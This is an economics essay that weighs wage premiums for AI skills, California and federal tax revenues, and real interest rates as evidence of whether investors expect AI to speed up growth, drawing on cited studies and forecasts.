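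In *Skills or Degree?* (2023), Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany studied 11 million British job adverts from 2018 to mid-2024. AI jobs paid around 75% more than the average job. After adjusting for year, region, industry, experience, education and broad occupation, the premium was 23%, compared with 13% for a master's degree.

The adjustment is still coarse because it sorts all occupations into nine groups, and the one for professionals includes nurses, accountants and programmers. Employers also asked for 15 or 16 skills on average in AI jobs, compared with about five in other jobs, so part of the 23% may be pay for having more skills.

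The premium is smaller still when comparing jobs within a single company. *New Skills, Higher Pay?* (Koll, Li and Tavares, 2026) used 53 million US job adverts from 2020 to 2024 to compare jobs that the same company advertised in the same year, adjusting for detailed occupation, county and the number of skills listed. Newly emerged AI skills added 7.6% to pay. Skills for building AI tools added about 9%, and skills for using them about 4%.

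In their strictest comparison, which also matches occupation, industry and county together, the pay premium was about 6% for building AI and 1.4% for using it. On an $80,000 salary, 1.4% is about $1,100 a year, while PwC's 62% would be nearly $50,000.

*The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market*, an older study by Azar, Alekseeva and colleagues, found much the same in US job adverts from 2010 to 2019. Adverts asking for AI skills offered 11% more than others from the same company and 5% more than others with the same job title, according to the highlights reproduced by Job Market Monitor (2022). Companies that wanted more AI skills also paid more for jobs unrelated to AI, which helps explain why simple averages exaggerate the premium.

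| Study | Adverts | What it compares | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone and colleagues | UK, 2018–2024 | AI jobs and the average job | About 75% |
| PwC | 27 countries, 2025 | AI and other jobs in the same industry | 62% |
| Lightcast | US, 2024 | AI and other jobs | 28% |
| Bone and colleagues | UK, 2018–2024 | Jobs in the same broad occupation, industry and region, with similar requirements | 23% |
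| Azar and colleagues | US, 2010–2019 | Jobs at the same company | 11% |
| Koll and colleagues | US, 2020–2024 | Jobs at the same company, adjusted for occupation, county and number of skills | 7.6% |
| Azar and colleagues | US, 2010–2019 | Jobs with the same title | 5% |
| Koll and colleagues | US, 2020–2024 | As above, with occupation, industry and county matched together | 4% |

The small figures are closer to what a worker would gain from learning an AI skill and staying in a similar job. They may understate the benefit, since the skill could also help her move to a better-paid occupation or company. In an experiment with 1,700 recruiters, adding AI skills to otherwise identical résumés raised the chance of an interview by 8% to 15%, according to the World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality*.

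### What job adverts leave out

All these estimates depend on adverts that state the pay. Batra, Michaud and Mongey (2023) found in *Online Job Posts Contain Very Little Wage Information* that only 14% of US adverts gave any pay information. Most of those gave a range, typically as wide as $32,000 to $42,000. In high-wage occupations, advertised pay was 20% below official wage data, and high-wage companies gave the least pay information.

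More employers now publish pay, partly because ten US states require it. The share of US job adverts with salary information has more than tripled since 2018, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. This makes recent estimates more accurate but harder to compare with earlier ones. If well-paid software companies start publishing salaries because of a new law, the measured premium can rise even if nobody earns more.

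Adverts also rarely state the value of shares, so they would leave out about two-thirds of what OpenAI spent on its London staff. This makes them a poor guide to pay for people with the scarcest skills, where employers have the strongest reasons to consider the future when setting pay.

### Young workers and jobs that AI can do

Faster growth from AI would probably not raise everyone's pay, because some workers would compete with AI. According to *The AI wage premium hit 62%* (Smith, 2026), the investment firm Apollo analyzed 321 US occupations and found that, after 2023, real wages grew about 6.7% more slowly in occupations where people use AI than in others.

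PwC found the opposite for companies. Since 2018, staff costs per employee have risen 24% in the industries most exposed to AI and 17% in the least exposed. Both findings can be right because a company that hires more senior staff and fewer juniors raises its average pay even if nobody gets a raise. PwC also counts only larger companies that survived the whole period.

The clearest change is in early-career hiring. In August 2026, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. In PwC's data on four countries, mostly from US job adverts, early-career openings have grown in every group of occupations except the quarter most exposed to AI, where they have been flat. PwC warns that AI may not be the cause.

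Hiring a beginner is an investment, so it could reflect a company's expectations about AI. Suppose a company loses $25,000 a year on a new graduate for two years, or $50,000 in total, and then gains $10,000 a year from her experience. Over the next ten years it gets back $100,000. If it expects AI to take over her work after her fifth year, it gets back only $30,000, and it should not hire her even if AI can't do any of the work today.

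But a company would also hire fewer graduates if AI already did their tasks, or if it had hired too many in earlier years. Even if expectations are the reason, they are about what AI will do to a particular job, and the company need not expect the whole economy to grow faster.

### What computing students expect

Students choose a career years before they start earning, so their choices should reflect expectations about a more distant future than wages do. In an October 2025 survey by the Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments in North America, 62% of respondents reported that undergraduate computing enrollment had fallen that autumn. If students were following the AI wage premium, enrollment would be rising.

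This fits the weak market for beginners better than the headlines about researchers. It could also mean that students expect AI to do most programming, which is compatible with very fast growth. Students can also misjudge the future. The number of new computer science majors in the US roughly halved between 2000 and 2007, after the dot-com crash, but many more people later worked in software.

### Shortage or expected acceleration

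A shortage of AI skills and an expectation of faster growth would both raise pay now, but their other effects should differ. In a shortage, the premium should be highest for skills employers need right away and should shrink as more people learn them. If employers expected years of rapid growth, the premium should persist or widen even as more people learned the skills, and employers should be committing to high pay for years ahead. Pay should also rise in other occupations that take years to enter and that a faster-growing economy would need, such as power engineering.

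The premium for AI skills in ordinary jobs has not widened. The two closest like-for-like comparisons put it at 5% for 2010–2019 and 4% for 2020–2024, although their methods differ and neither covers the past two years. Adverts for AI jobs rose by 69% in 2025, but PwC's estimate of the premium rose only from 57% to 62%, which means that pay in those jobs rose about 3% relative to other pay. Fortune (2025) reported that the supply of workers with AI skills had stayed flat, but in that case so much extra demand should have raised pay much more. It is more likely that many people can learn these skills quickly.

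The British data also suggest that advertised pay follows current hiring. In Bone and colleagues' study, the premium was higher in occupations where employers sought AI skills for a larger share of jobs, but it was not related to how fast that share had been growing. Advertised pay for AI jobs dipped between early 2022 and mid-2023, when technology companies were laying people off. ChatGPT was released in the middle of that period, and investors were already buying shares in the companies most exposed to it.

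Offers from employers outside the leading laboratories look more like responses to a shortage. *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (Main Street Independent, 2026) reports that the startup Serval was offering a $30,000 signing bonus and a $10,000 vacation to fill 100 engineering jobs in autumn 2026. A one-time payment suits an employer that needs people now but does not want to commit to higher salaries.

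Leading researchers are the exception. Their pay has risen steeply, and some employers have committed to it for years. Expectations of faster growth would produce this, but so would a race between a few rich companies to hire the same 2,000 people. It would be stronger evidence of such expectations if scarce workers outside AI were also getting long-term, high-paying offers, but so far the large offers on record come almost entirely from AI companies.

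## Tax revenues

Much of the highest pay in AI comes as shares, and the tax on those shares reaches the government within days of payment. When investors expect more from AI and share prices rise, tax revenues can rise before AI has raised anyone's output. Other taxes are due only after a sale, a profit or a purchase. Comparing revenue from the two groups can help show how much of a boom is in share prices and how much is in earnings and spending.

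### When each tax arrives

California is the best place to look for these signs in tax revenue, because many of the leading AI companies have their headquarters there and the state taxes high incomes heavily. Official totals of the income tax that employers withhold from pay come out every weekday. This withholding makes up about 70% of the state's income tax, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser.

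A common form of share pay is the restricted stock unit, a promise of shares that the company delivers in batches, often monthly or quarterly. When a batch arrives, the employer usually sells part of it at once to pay the income tax.

| Tax | What triggers it | When the money arrives | What higher expectations do on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding on share pay | An employee receives shares | Within days | Raise it, through the share price |
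| Capital gains tax | An investor sells shares | Often the next spring, up to 15 months after the sale | Raise it, but only if investors sell |
| Corporate tax | A company makes a taxable profit | Instalments during the year, then a final payment | Nothing, or lower it while companies invest |
| Sales tax | A customer buys taxed goods | Within a few months | Raise it a little, if shareholders spend their gains |

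The delay in collecting capital gains tax depends on when in the year an investor sells. An investor who sells on 31 December 2025 may owe the tax by mid-April 2026, but if she sells a day later, the final payment may not be due until April 2027. Minnesota Management and Budget's *Budget & Economic Forecast* (2025) allows for final payments as late as 15 October. Investors who expect shares to keep rising also have a reason not to sell, so optimism can delay this tax as well as increase it.

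California's tax collections lag the stock market by several months. The Pacific Research Institute's *Stock Market Volatility Is a Growing Threat to California's Upcoming Budget* finds that growth in the state's income tax trails the Nasdaq index by about ten months. Sisney's *S&P 500 dips below state forecast assumptions* cites the Legislative Analyst's finding that collections usually trail major market turns by up to a year.

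Expectations of faster growth can reduce corporate tax. A company that buys $1 billion of chips to prepare for future demand can deduct the whole price from its federal taxable profit that year, which saves it $210 million in tax. Companies can also deduct pay in shares at its value on the day employees receive it. A higher share price therefore increases the employees' income tax and reduces their employer's corporate tax.

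### Why tax on share pay can fall without a crash

Companies usually set share pay in dollars and then convert it into a number of shares, so the tax depends on how much the share price has risen in the past few years. Suppose a company promises an employee $100,000 of new shares every year, with each year's promise delivered in four equal yearly batches. If the share price stays steady, she receives $100,000 of shares a year.

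If the price doubles and stays there, she receives $200,000 in the first year, because all her batches date from before the rise. But each new $100,000 promise buys only half as many shares, so her income from shares falls to $175,000 in the second year, $150,000 in the third and $125,000 in the fourth, before returning to $100,000 in the fifth. By then the government's extra revenue has disappeared, even though the share price never fell.

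When share prices rise, tax receipts from share pay rise later and only temporarily. These receipts can confirm that employees made money from the higher prices, but they add little independent evidence about what investors expect.

### California's income tax boom

Tech companies' share pay accounted for about 5% of California's income tax withholding in 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic IPO delivers US$1 billion income tax boost to California* (2026). The figure reached about 10% in the first half of 2024 and stayed there in 2025, or roughly $10 billion a year. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026) puts it at 13%, or about $14 billion a year, in December 2026. Nearly 40% of the growth in withholding that year came from share pay.

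These figures are estimates because the office works from company accounts and has to assume how many of each company's employees live in California. The latest estimate covers ten large companies and leaves out Anthropic.

Other withholding also grew faster than the job market can explain. In late 2025 it was rising by about 8% a year, while employment was flat and total pay rose only about 2%. The office suspects that share prices were responsible here too, in ways it cannot yet measure. When the stock market slumped in 2022, fourth-quarter withholding fell by nearly $3 billion from a year earlier. Jobs and wages had barely changed, and restricted stock units explained only a small part of the fall.

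In November 2025, the office estimated that the rise in AI shares had boosted California's tax collections by about $11 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI stock gains boost California revenue by $11 billion* (2025). The top 1% of earners pay nearly half of the state's income tax, so gains for a small group can greatly increase total revenue.

Corporate and sales taxes, which depend on profits and spending, fell short of forecasts at the same time. The office cut its estimate of corporate tax revenue by $1 billion for fiscal year 2024–25, which ended in June 2025, and by $3 billion for 2025–26. It also cut its estimate of sales tax revenue by $400 million for each year, according to the Washington Examiner's *California reports corporate, sales tax revenue estimates down amid stock growth*. The office concluded that the surge in income tax came from the stock market rather than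 from a clear improvement in the state's economy.

That conclusion is reasonable, but weak corporate and sales tax revenues are imperfect measures of AI's effects. Deductions for paying employees in shares probably reduced corporate tax revenue. California's sales tax applied to software sold on a disc but not to downloads, so most spending on AI services was exempt from it. In May 2026 the governor proposed taxing downloaded and remotely accessed software from 2027.

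That same month, the Legislative Analyst's Office forecast $25 billion more from the three largest taxes over three fiscal years than the governor's January budget had assumed, almost entirely because of income tax. The governor's forecasters raised their January estimate of revenue by only $16 billion. The office's forecasts for the two taxes on income and profits, from *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026), show how it interpreted the boom.

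| Fiscal year | Personal income tax ($ billion) | Corporation tax ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 131.3 | 41.8 |
| 2025–26 | 152.4 | 45.3 |
| 2026–27 | 146.7 | 45.1 |
| 2027–28 | 141.1 | 45.7 |
| 2028–29 | 149.6 | 47.4 |

The office forecast that income tax revenue would jump by 16% in one year, then fall for two years, and still be below its peak in 2028–29. A forecaster who expected AI to speed up growth would have predicted that revenue would keep rising. But the office has a reason to be cautious, because a state that overspends must later cut services, so its forecast is weak evidence of what investors believe.

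The boom also looks larger than it is because it started from a low point. In May the office put the rise in income tax over three years at nearly 50%. But collections had fallen by 25% in 2022–23, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Updated "Big Three" Revenue Outlook*. If collections were 100 in 2021–22, they would have fallen to 75 and then risen to about 112, which is growth of about 3% a year over the four years, before adjusting for inflation.

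### The tax on Anthropic's listing

Some private companies deliver shares to staff only after the employee has stayed long enough and the company has listed or been sold. Employees then owe tax on several years of share pay at once. RTTNews' *California Poised For Tax Windfall From SpaceX, OpenAI And Anthropic IPOs* (2026) reports that Meta's 2012 listing brought California about $1.3 billion in tax revenue when the company was worth roughly $104 billion.

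Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought California about $1 billion, although the company was worth more than ten times as much as Meta had been at its listing. Per dollar of company value, using Anthropic's fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion at the offer price, the state received about a nineteenth of what it had received from Meta. One reason is that employees of private companies now have more ways to sell shares before a listing, including tender offers, in which investors buy shares from staff. Other employees give shares to charity or borrow against them. At SpaceX, which listed earlier in the year, many employees had already paid tax on their shares, so its listing brought in less.

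Anthropic's $1 billion is still a clear example of tax revenue based on expectations, because the share price used to calculate its employees' tax depended mostly on expected future profits.

The payment also shows that a single month's figures can be misleading. November withholding was 42% higher than a year earlier, but $1 billion of the increase came from the listing and $1.6 billion from the timing of a holiday. Without them, the increase would have been about 8%. The previous winter, withholding exceeded recent projections by 15% in December, then fell below its year-earlier level in January, largely because of the timing of payments around New Year.

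### What a market slump does to receipts

Such revenue has fallen quickly in past slumps. In a March 2026 analysis, the Legislative Analyst's Office found that major market downturns had led to 30% drops in income tax revenue that lasted three years, while short, small downturns had little lasting effect. A 30% drop from the 2025–26 level would cost the state about $46 billion a year. The office warned in May that a repeat of the dot-com crash could leave a revenue shortfall of $100 billion.

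The office's November 2026 outlook was better for the short run but more pessimistic about what would follow. Revenue was running $11 billion above the June estimates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California* (2026). The match with the previous year's $11 billion is a coincidence. Riquelmy's *California advised to watch for stock market bust when budgeting* reports that about $13 billion of required spending more than offset the gain, leaving a $2 billion deficit for 2027–28.

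The office expected deficits of about $15 billion in 2028–29 and almost $20 billion by 2030–31. If the stock market peaked at the end of 2026 and crashed during 2027, deficits would reach around $35 billion a year from 2028–29. Deficits would grow by less than the drop in revenue, partly because the state constitution ties school funding and reserve deposits to revenue.

Gabriel Petek, who heads the office, described the market as in "classical speculative bubble territory". The report's evidence is that shares were more expensive relative to profits than at any time except the dot-com boom. That supports the view that share prices depend on expectations, but it can't show whether the expectations are mistaken. Shares would also be expensive relative to current profits if investors were correctly expecting AI to speed up growth.

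The office's fiscal analyst Ann Hollingshead said in Jefferson Public Radio's *California's budget outlook has improved, but state remains vulnerable to market downturn* (2026) that markets fall within hours or days, while the state draws up its budget about 18 months in advance. The revenue forecast rose in the November outlook even though chip shares had already fallen far below their June record.

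### Where taxes follow profits

Washington State shows the same split as California on a smaller scale. Its June 2026 forecast cut expected revenue for 2025–27 by $427 million because the economy was weaker than forecasters had assumed in February. Unexpectedly high capital gains tax revenue for 2025 made up for the cut, according to the Washington Research Council's *Slower economic activity reduces the revenue forecast, but the budget outlook improves*.

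The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management's *Consensus Revenue Forecast* found that strong earnings at large listed companies had lifted corporate taxes above the state's March forecast, and that three years of rising share prices had lifted income tax. So profits were growing as well as share prices. But companies can earn high profits while the economy grows at its usual rate, and the main threat to growth in the forecast is high energy prices.

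Governments also collect tax on chipmakers' profits with a delay. In South Korea, the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix make their final tax payment for each year the following spring. The jump in memory prices in early 2026 should therefore raise Korean corporate tax revenue in 2026 and 2027, even if share prices fall in the meantime. Such a rise would confirm that customers had paid high prices for chips, but not that anyone expected them to keep doing so.

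Share prices are also less closely tied to taxes at the national level, where ordinary wages matter more. In the early 2000s, after the dot-com crash, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, concluded that knowing how the market had performed was of limited use in projecting federal receipts.

### Why faster growth could make federal debt safer

Investors who lend to the US government depend on its future tax revenue. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth would bring in so much extra tax that government bonds would become more valuable. If so, good news about AI could lower their yields, which may help explain why yields have tended to fall around releases of new AI models.

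Their argument starts from the primary surplus, which is what the government collects in tax minus everything it spends except interest. The government must ultimately repay its debt from these surpluses, so the debt should be worth their present value:

value of debt = present value of (taxes − spending other than interest)

Faster growth raises tax revenue far more than government spending. By the CBO's rules of thumb, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points slower each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion on mandatory spending, which covers programs such as Social Security that need no yearly vote. It would presumably also save $141 billion on interest, since the CBO expects slower growth to lower interest rates. The total deficit would be $388 billion larger. Faster growth would have roughly the opposite effects.

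Revenue responds strongly partly because income tax brackets rise with inflation but not with real incomes. As people become richer, more of their income falls into higher brackets, an effect called real bracket creep.

Spending responds little to growth because Medicare costs depend mainly on the number of old people, and Congress sets much of the rest by vote. Social Security adjusts slowly because a new retiree's pension depends on past wages, but later increases only match inflation. Faster wage growth therefore affects the total bill only as new retirees replace old ones. Lustig and his co-authors estimate that a 1% rise in GDP raises Social Security spending by 0.25% over ten years and about 0.81% after thirty.

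### What 0.1 points of growth would be worth

Lustig and his co-authors apply these responses to the CBO's 30-year forecast. The government expects to run deficits throughout that period, so the present value of its surpluses up to 2055 is minus $12.5 trillion. But investors were paying $32.1 trillion for the debt. They therefore assume that surpluses after 2055 are worth $44.6 trillion today, the amount needed to reach the market price.

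If productivity grows 0.1 percentage points faster, the first figure improves to minus $11.2 trillion. The second stays the same, because surpluses after 2055 are larger but higher interest rates reduce their present value by almost exactly as much. The debt is then worth $33.4 trillion, a gain of $1.3 trillion. If interest rates did not rise with growth, the gain would be $2.5 trillion.

Half a percentage point of extra growth would add $6.5 trillion to the value of the federal debt. The debt would reach about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

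The paper's summary gives two inconsistent sets of figures. It says revenue rises 1.07% for each 1% rise in GDP in one place and 1.53% in another, and that yields fall 70 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in one place and 101 in another. The CBO's $572 billion fits the higher revenue figure. Ten years of growth 0.1 points slower leaves GDP about 0.55% lower on average. The $572 billion is about 0.8% of the roughly $70 trillion the government should collect in that time, so revenue falls about 1.5 times as much as GDP in percentage terms.

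The $1.3 trillion valuation seems to use the lower response. It is 4% of the value of the debt, about the average gain on Treasury bonds when yields fall by 70 basis points. A fall of 101 basis points would mean a gain of about $1.9 trillion, roughly what the higher response would produce. The two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the calculation, and $1.3 trillion is the more cautious result.

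Even the cautious figure is large for such a small change in growth. Germany's state development bank, KfW (2026), lists forecasts in which AI adds between 0.06 and 0.3 points a year to growth. Those gains would be worth proportionally about $0.8 trillion to $3.9 trillion to bondholders, and none of them would count as expected acceleration. So a fall in yields for this reason could mean only that investors had become slightly more hopeful about ordinary growth.

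The CBO's forecast already includes a 0.1-point boost from AI, so a further 0.1 points would have to come from AI adding more than the CBO expects.

### Whether bondholders would receive the gain

A Treasury bond promises fixed payments in dollars, so lenders do not receive more when the government becomes richer. They gain only if they had doubted that they would be repaid in full, or had feared that inflation would reduce what the money could buy.

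In the paper's breakdown of the 101-point fall, about 39 points come from lower expected inflation, 44 from a smaller term premium (the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds), and 17 from the premium investors pay because Treasuries are safe and easy to sell. If investors had no such worries to begin with, nearly all the benefit of faster growth would go to taxpayers.

For the same reason, the paper's inference that bondholders gain from uncertainty about AI looks wrong. It rests on a calculation that an extra percentage point of growth would raise the value of the debt by 108%, while a point less would lower it by only 87%. But for bonds with fixed payments to double in price, their yields would have to fall far below zero. More likely, faster growth would make the government's surpluses worth much more than its debt, and taxpayers would keep the difference. Lenders whose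 gains are limited usually lose when the borrower's income becomes less certain.

Lustig and his co-authors recognize the most obvious objection to their main argument, that Congress may give the extra revenue away. Federal receipts rose from 17.5% of GDP in 1992 to 20.8% in 2000, and the government briefly ran surpluses. Congress then cut taxes in 2001 and 2003, and the surpluses disappeared within a couple of years, though the dot-com crash also reduced receipts. A windfall can easily be lost this way because voters tend to welcome tax cuts after good years and resist tax increases after bad ones.

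Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) raise a related problem with spending in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, a World Commerce Review column based on that paper, agrees that faster growth would improve the budget under current laws, but finds that much of the improvement depends on policymakers spending differently than they have in the past. The CBO's rules, for instance, assume that Congress would not vote for any extra spending when the economy grew faster. If the spending that Congress votes on each year, about 5.5% of GDP, kept pace with the extra growth, it would use up roughly $120 billion of the $388 billion gained over ten years.

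AI could also reduce the gain directly. According to Bove (2026), economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve estimate that AI could cut federal deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that more than half of this could vanish. The Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* names five forces that could offset the windfall:

- longer lives, which would raise spending on pensions and health care;
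- support for workers who lose their jobs;
- a shift of income from wages to capital, which could lower the average tax rate;
- higher interest payments on the debt;
- military spending in an AI arms race.

The shift from wages to capital matters most for the bond argument, because the CBO's rules apply to growth that raises wages and profits together. The government collects income and payroll tax on wages as soon as workers earn them. If the same income went to shareholders, the company would pay corporate tax, but much of the shareholders' own gain would go untaxed until they sold. AI could therefore make the country much richer while raising less tax revenue than the rules imply.

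The Budget Lab at Yale found that the debt would level off as a share of the economy if productivity grew strongly without mass unemployment, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). If many people lost their jobs and the government helped them, AI would still improve public finances, but by less.

Even if investors believed all this, yields might not fully reflect it. Lustig (2026) argues in *America's Risky Debt* that central banks' purchases of Treasuries make bond prices a weaker signal of public finances. A central bank that buys bonds to steer the economy does not demand a higher yield when the budget worsens, or accept a lower one because AI might improve it.

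## What faster growth should do to interest rates

If people expect faster growth, real interest rates (interest rates after expected inflation) should rise, even on government debt that investors are sure will be repaid. People who expect to be far richer in 2045 have little reason to save for then, and people who doubt they will be alive in 2045 have even less. If many people save less, borrowers must offer higher rates to attract lenders.

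Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to test investors' beliefs about AI in an online post in January 2023. They expanded the post into a paper that November, and the latest version dates from June 2026. Interest rates have an advantage over share prices for this test because rates should rise whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

### The formula

Standard models of saving lead to this formula:

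real rate = impatience + extinction risk + (aversion × growth) − allowance for uncertainty

Impatience is the yearly return people would want for waiting even if their income never changed. Extinction risk is the yearly chance that nobody survives to be repaid. Growth is the yearly rate at which people's consumption rises, and aversion measures how much they dislike having far more to spend in some years than in others. When someone becomes twice as rich, an extra dollar matters half as much to them if their aversion is 1 and a quarter as much if it is 2.

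If impatience is 1%, aversion is 1 and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. A yearly extinction risk of 1% would raise it to 4%. If there were no extinction risk and growth were instead certain to be 30% a year, the threshold Chow and his co-authors use for transformative AI, the real rate would be 31%. Real rates in the data they collected never exceeded 5%.

The allowance for uncertainty is half the square of aversion, multiplied by the variance of growth. It lowers the rate because people who might end up poorer than they expect save more as a precaution. Ordinary fluctuations in growth have little effect. If growth typically strays two percentage points from its average, the allowance is only 0.02 points at an aversion of 1. It becomes large when nobody knows whether growth will be 2% or 10% for decades.

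### What a chance of a boom adds

If everyone learned today that growth would jump from 2% to 10% in ten years and stay there, a 30-year bond would cover ten years at a real rate of 3% and twenty at 11%. Its yield should then be the average, about 8.3%. If people learned only that the jump had a 10% chance of happening, the yield would rise from 3% to just 3.3%. The table shows the 30-year rate for other probabilities of the jump, and for the same probabilities that AI kills everyone before the bond pays out.

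| Chance | 30-year real rate if AI may bring 10% growth | 30-year real rate if AI may kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% | Nobody would lend |

The rate rises slowly at first because the bond pays the same amount whether or not the boom comes. After 30 years, people consume 1.8 times as much as they do today without the boom and 9 times as much with it, so an extra dollar matters only a fifth as much to them if the boom comes. Buyers therefore value the bond mostly for what it would be worth without the boom. If the rate followed average expected growth, a 50% chance of a boom would give 5.7%, but the allowance for uncertainty lowers it to 4.7%.

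There is also a limit to how much a small chance of very fast growth can raise yields. At worst, a bond's payment would be worthless in that future, so a 10% chance of it can lower the bond's value by at most 10%. For a bond that pays in 30 years, that adds at most about 0.35 percentage points to the yield, even if growth would be 30% or 100% a year.

A low real rate is therefore good evidence that investors do not widely believe a boom is nearly certain, but weak evidence that they give it less than a one-in-ten chance. A moderate yield of 4.7% could mean that investors see a 50% chance of 10% growth, that they are certain growth will be about 4.5% from the tenth year on, or that they have simply become more impatient.

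Comparing bonds of different lengths would help a little. In this example, the boom starts only when the 10-year bond has paid out, so the chance of a boom affects rates on longer bonds but leaves the 10-year rate at 3%.

### Evidence from other countries

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real rates in their November 2023 paper. Earlier researchers had mostly estimated real rates by subtracting a statistical forecast of inflation from ordinary interest rates. Chow's team instead used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and for a larger sample they subtracted professional forecasters' predictions of inflation over the next ten years. The forecasts covered 89 countries over about 30 years.

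When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast for a country by one percentage point, its real rate tended to rise too. Estimates of the rise ranged from 0.2 to 1 point and averaged 0.53. At that average, if growth were certain to be 10% from the tenth year on, the 30-year rate would rise by about 2.8 points, roughly half of what the formula gives with an aversion of 1.

Higher growth forecasts consistently went with higher real rates, but changes in the forecasts explained at most 10% of the changes in real rates in any of these comparisons. Other influences, such as aging populations and longer retirements, matter more in ordinary times. Chow and his co-authors expect a change as large as transformative AI to outweigh them. That is plausible if a boom is nearly certain, but not if there is only a 10% chance of one.

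The forecasters in the sample also never predicted anything close to an eight-point jump in growth, so applying the estimates to one means extrapolating far beyond their forecasts. To remove unreliable data, the main tests left out every case in which forecast growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. Including those cases gave results in the same direction, most of them statistically significant.

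A simpler comparison covers the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, where higher real yields tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But only a few decades of data exist, and the periods overlap. If growth and interest rates both drifted down for unrelated reasons, the graphs would look much the same. The 2023 paper described a planned test that could show causation, using announcements of new patents, but the test was not complete. Andrews and Farboodi report that the 2026 version still finds a positive link at medium maturities, while several studies of shorter-term rates found a modest or negative link.

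Part of that conflict may come from central banks. Raising interest rates slows the economy over a year or two, so high rates coincide with low growth. Over a decade or more, prices and wages have time to adjust, and the effect of growth on rates should dominate.

The evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner comes mostly from studies of individuals. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. In the US, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. There is little evidence for whole countries. In a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, saving was somewhat lower where people were more afraid of nuclear war.

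### The conclusion of 2023

Chow and his co-authors also calculated the interest rate that a forecast of AI would imply. They used the estimates of the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who put the chance of transformative AI at 2% a year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year after that. They assumed a 15% chance that such an AI would end humanity, and that the economy would otherwise grow by 30% a year.

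The model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI were impossible. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Changing the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% raised the model's rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because an extra dollar is worth almost as little to someone who has become immensely rich as to someone who is dead.

From this they concluded that either markets were right and transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Their conclusion was about rates at the time. The US 30-year real rate had averaged 0.7% during 2022, and in autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond yielding −2.4%. Rates had already risen by two percentage points during 2022, which they attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

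Interest rates are stronger evidence that investors did not think transformative AI was likely soon than that they gave it no modest chance of arriving later. In the model, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and a 50% chance by 2032 would have added 6.5. No such increase was visible, so investors as a group clearly did not hold those beliefs. But a 20% chance by 2043 would have added only 1.1 points, and a 10% chance 0.5. The model's rate without AI was already 1.2 points above the actual rate. Chow and his co-authors answer that other influences, such as precautionary saving, could explain this gap, and that the difference AI makes to the rate is more informative than its level. But outsiders can observe only the level, and an error of 1.2 points is large enough to hide the effect of a 20% chance.

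### Whether a believer can profit

Interest rates reflect the views of the best-informed investors only if those investors can gain by acting on them. Chow and his co-authors proposed two ways they could do so. The first is to borrow now and spend the money, for instance on research to make AI safe. If someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year borrows $10 at an interest rate of zero, she expects to repay only $5. Borrowing stays attractive to her until the rate reaches 100%, even if no one else comes to share her view.

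People who expect AI to bring wealth or extinction may borrow and spend more, but this would raise interest rates only if a great many ordinary savers came to expect the same. Lenders limit how much one person can borrow, and even a billionaire can consume only a tiny part of what the world saves. Low rates may therefore reflect the typical saver's beliefs even if a small group of experts disagrees.

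The second way is to bet that bond prices will fall. If real rates rose by three points, a fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would profit. Chow and his co-authors estimated that such a rise was worth about $1 trillion in the market for US Treasury bonds alone.

But this bet pays only if other investors come to agree while money is still useful. Profits are worth nothing if they arrive the day before extinction, and little if they arrive just before universal abundance. A trader who expects her buyers to reason the same way has no reason to bet first.

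Chow and his co-authors reply that this objection holds only if AI takes over almost overnight and investors don't see it coming. Their reply seems right for a gradual boom, in which rates could rise for years before anyone stopped caring about money, but it's less convincing for sudden extinction. Many people who expect powerful AI also think property will keep its value afterwards, so they have an ordinary reason to want the profits.

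Investors who expect a boom also have a better trade than betting against bonds. In the examples above, a 10% chance of a boom lowers the price of a 30-year bond by about 8% but raises a chipmaker's share price by 40%, from 100 to 140. An investor who believed in the boom and could make only one bet would buy the shares, so her trade would affect chip share prices far more than bond prices.

### How long a trader can wait

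A trader who is right about AI can still lose money for years. Suppose she bets against the 30-year bond, hoping for that 8% fall, but a recession first lowers real rates by one percentage point. The bond's price rises by about 35%, and she must put up more cash or close the bet at a loss more than four times the gain she hoped for.

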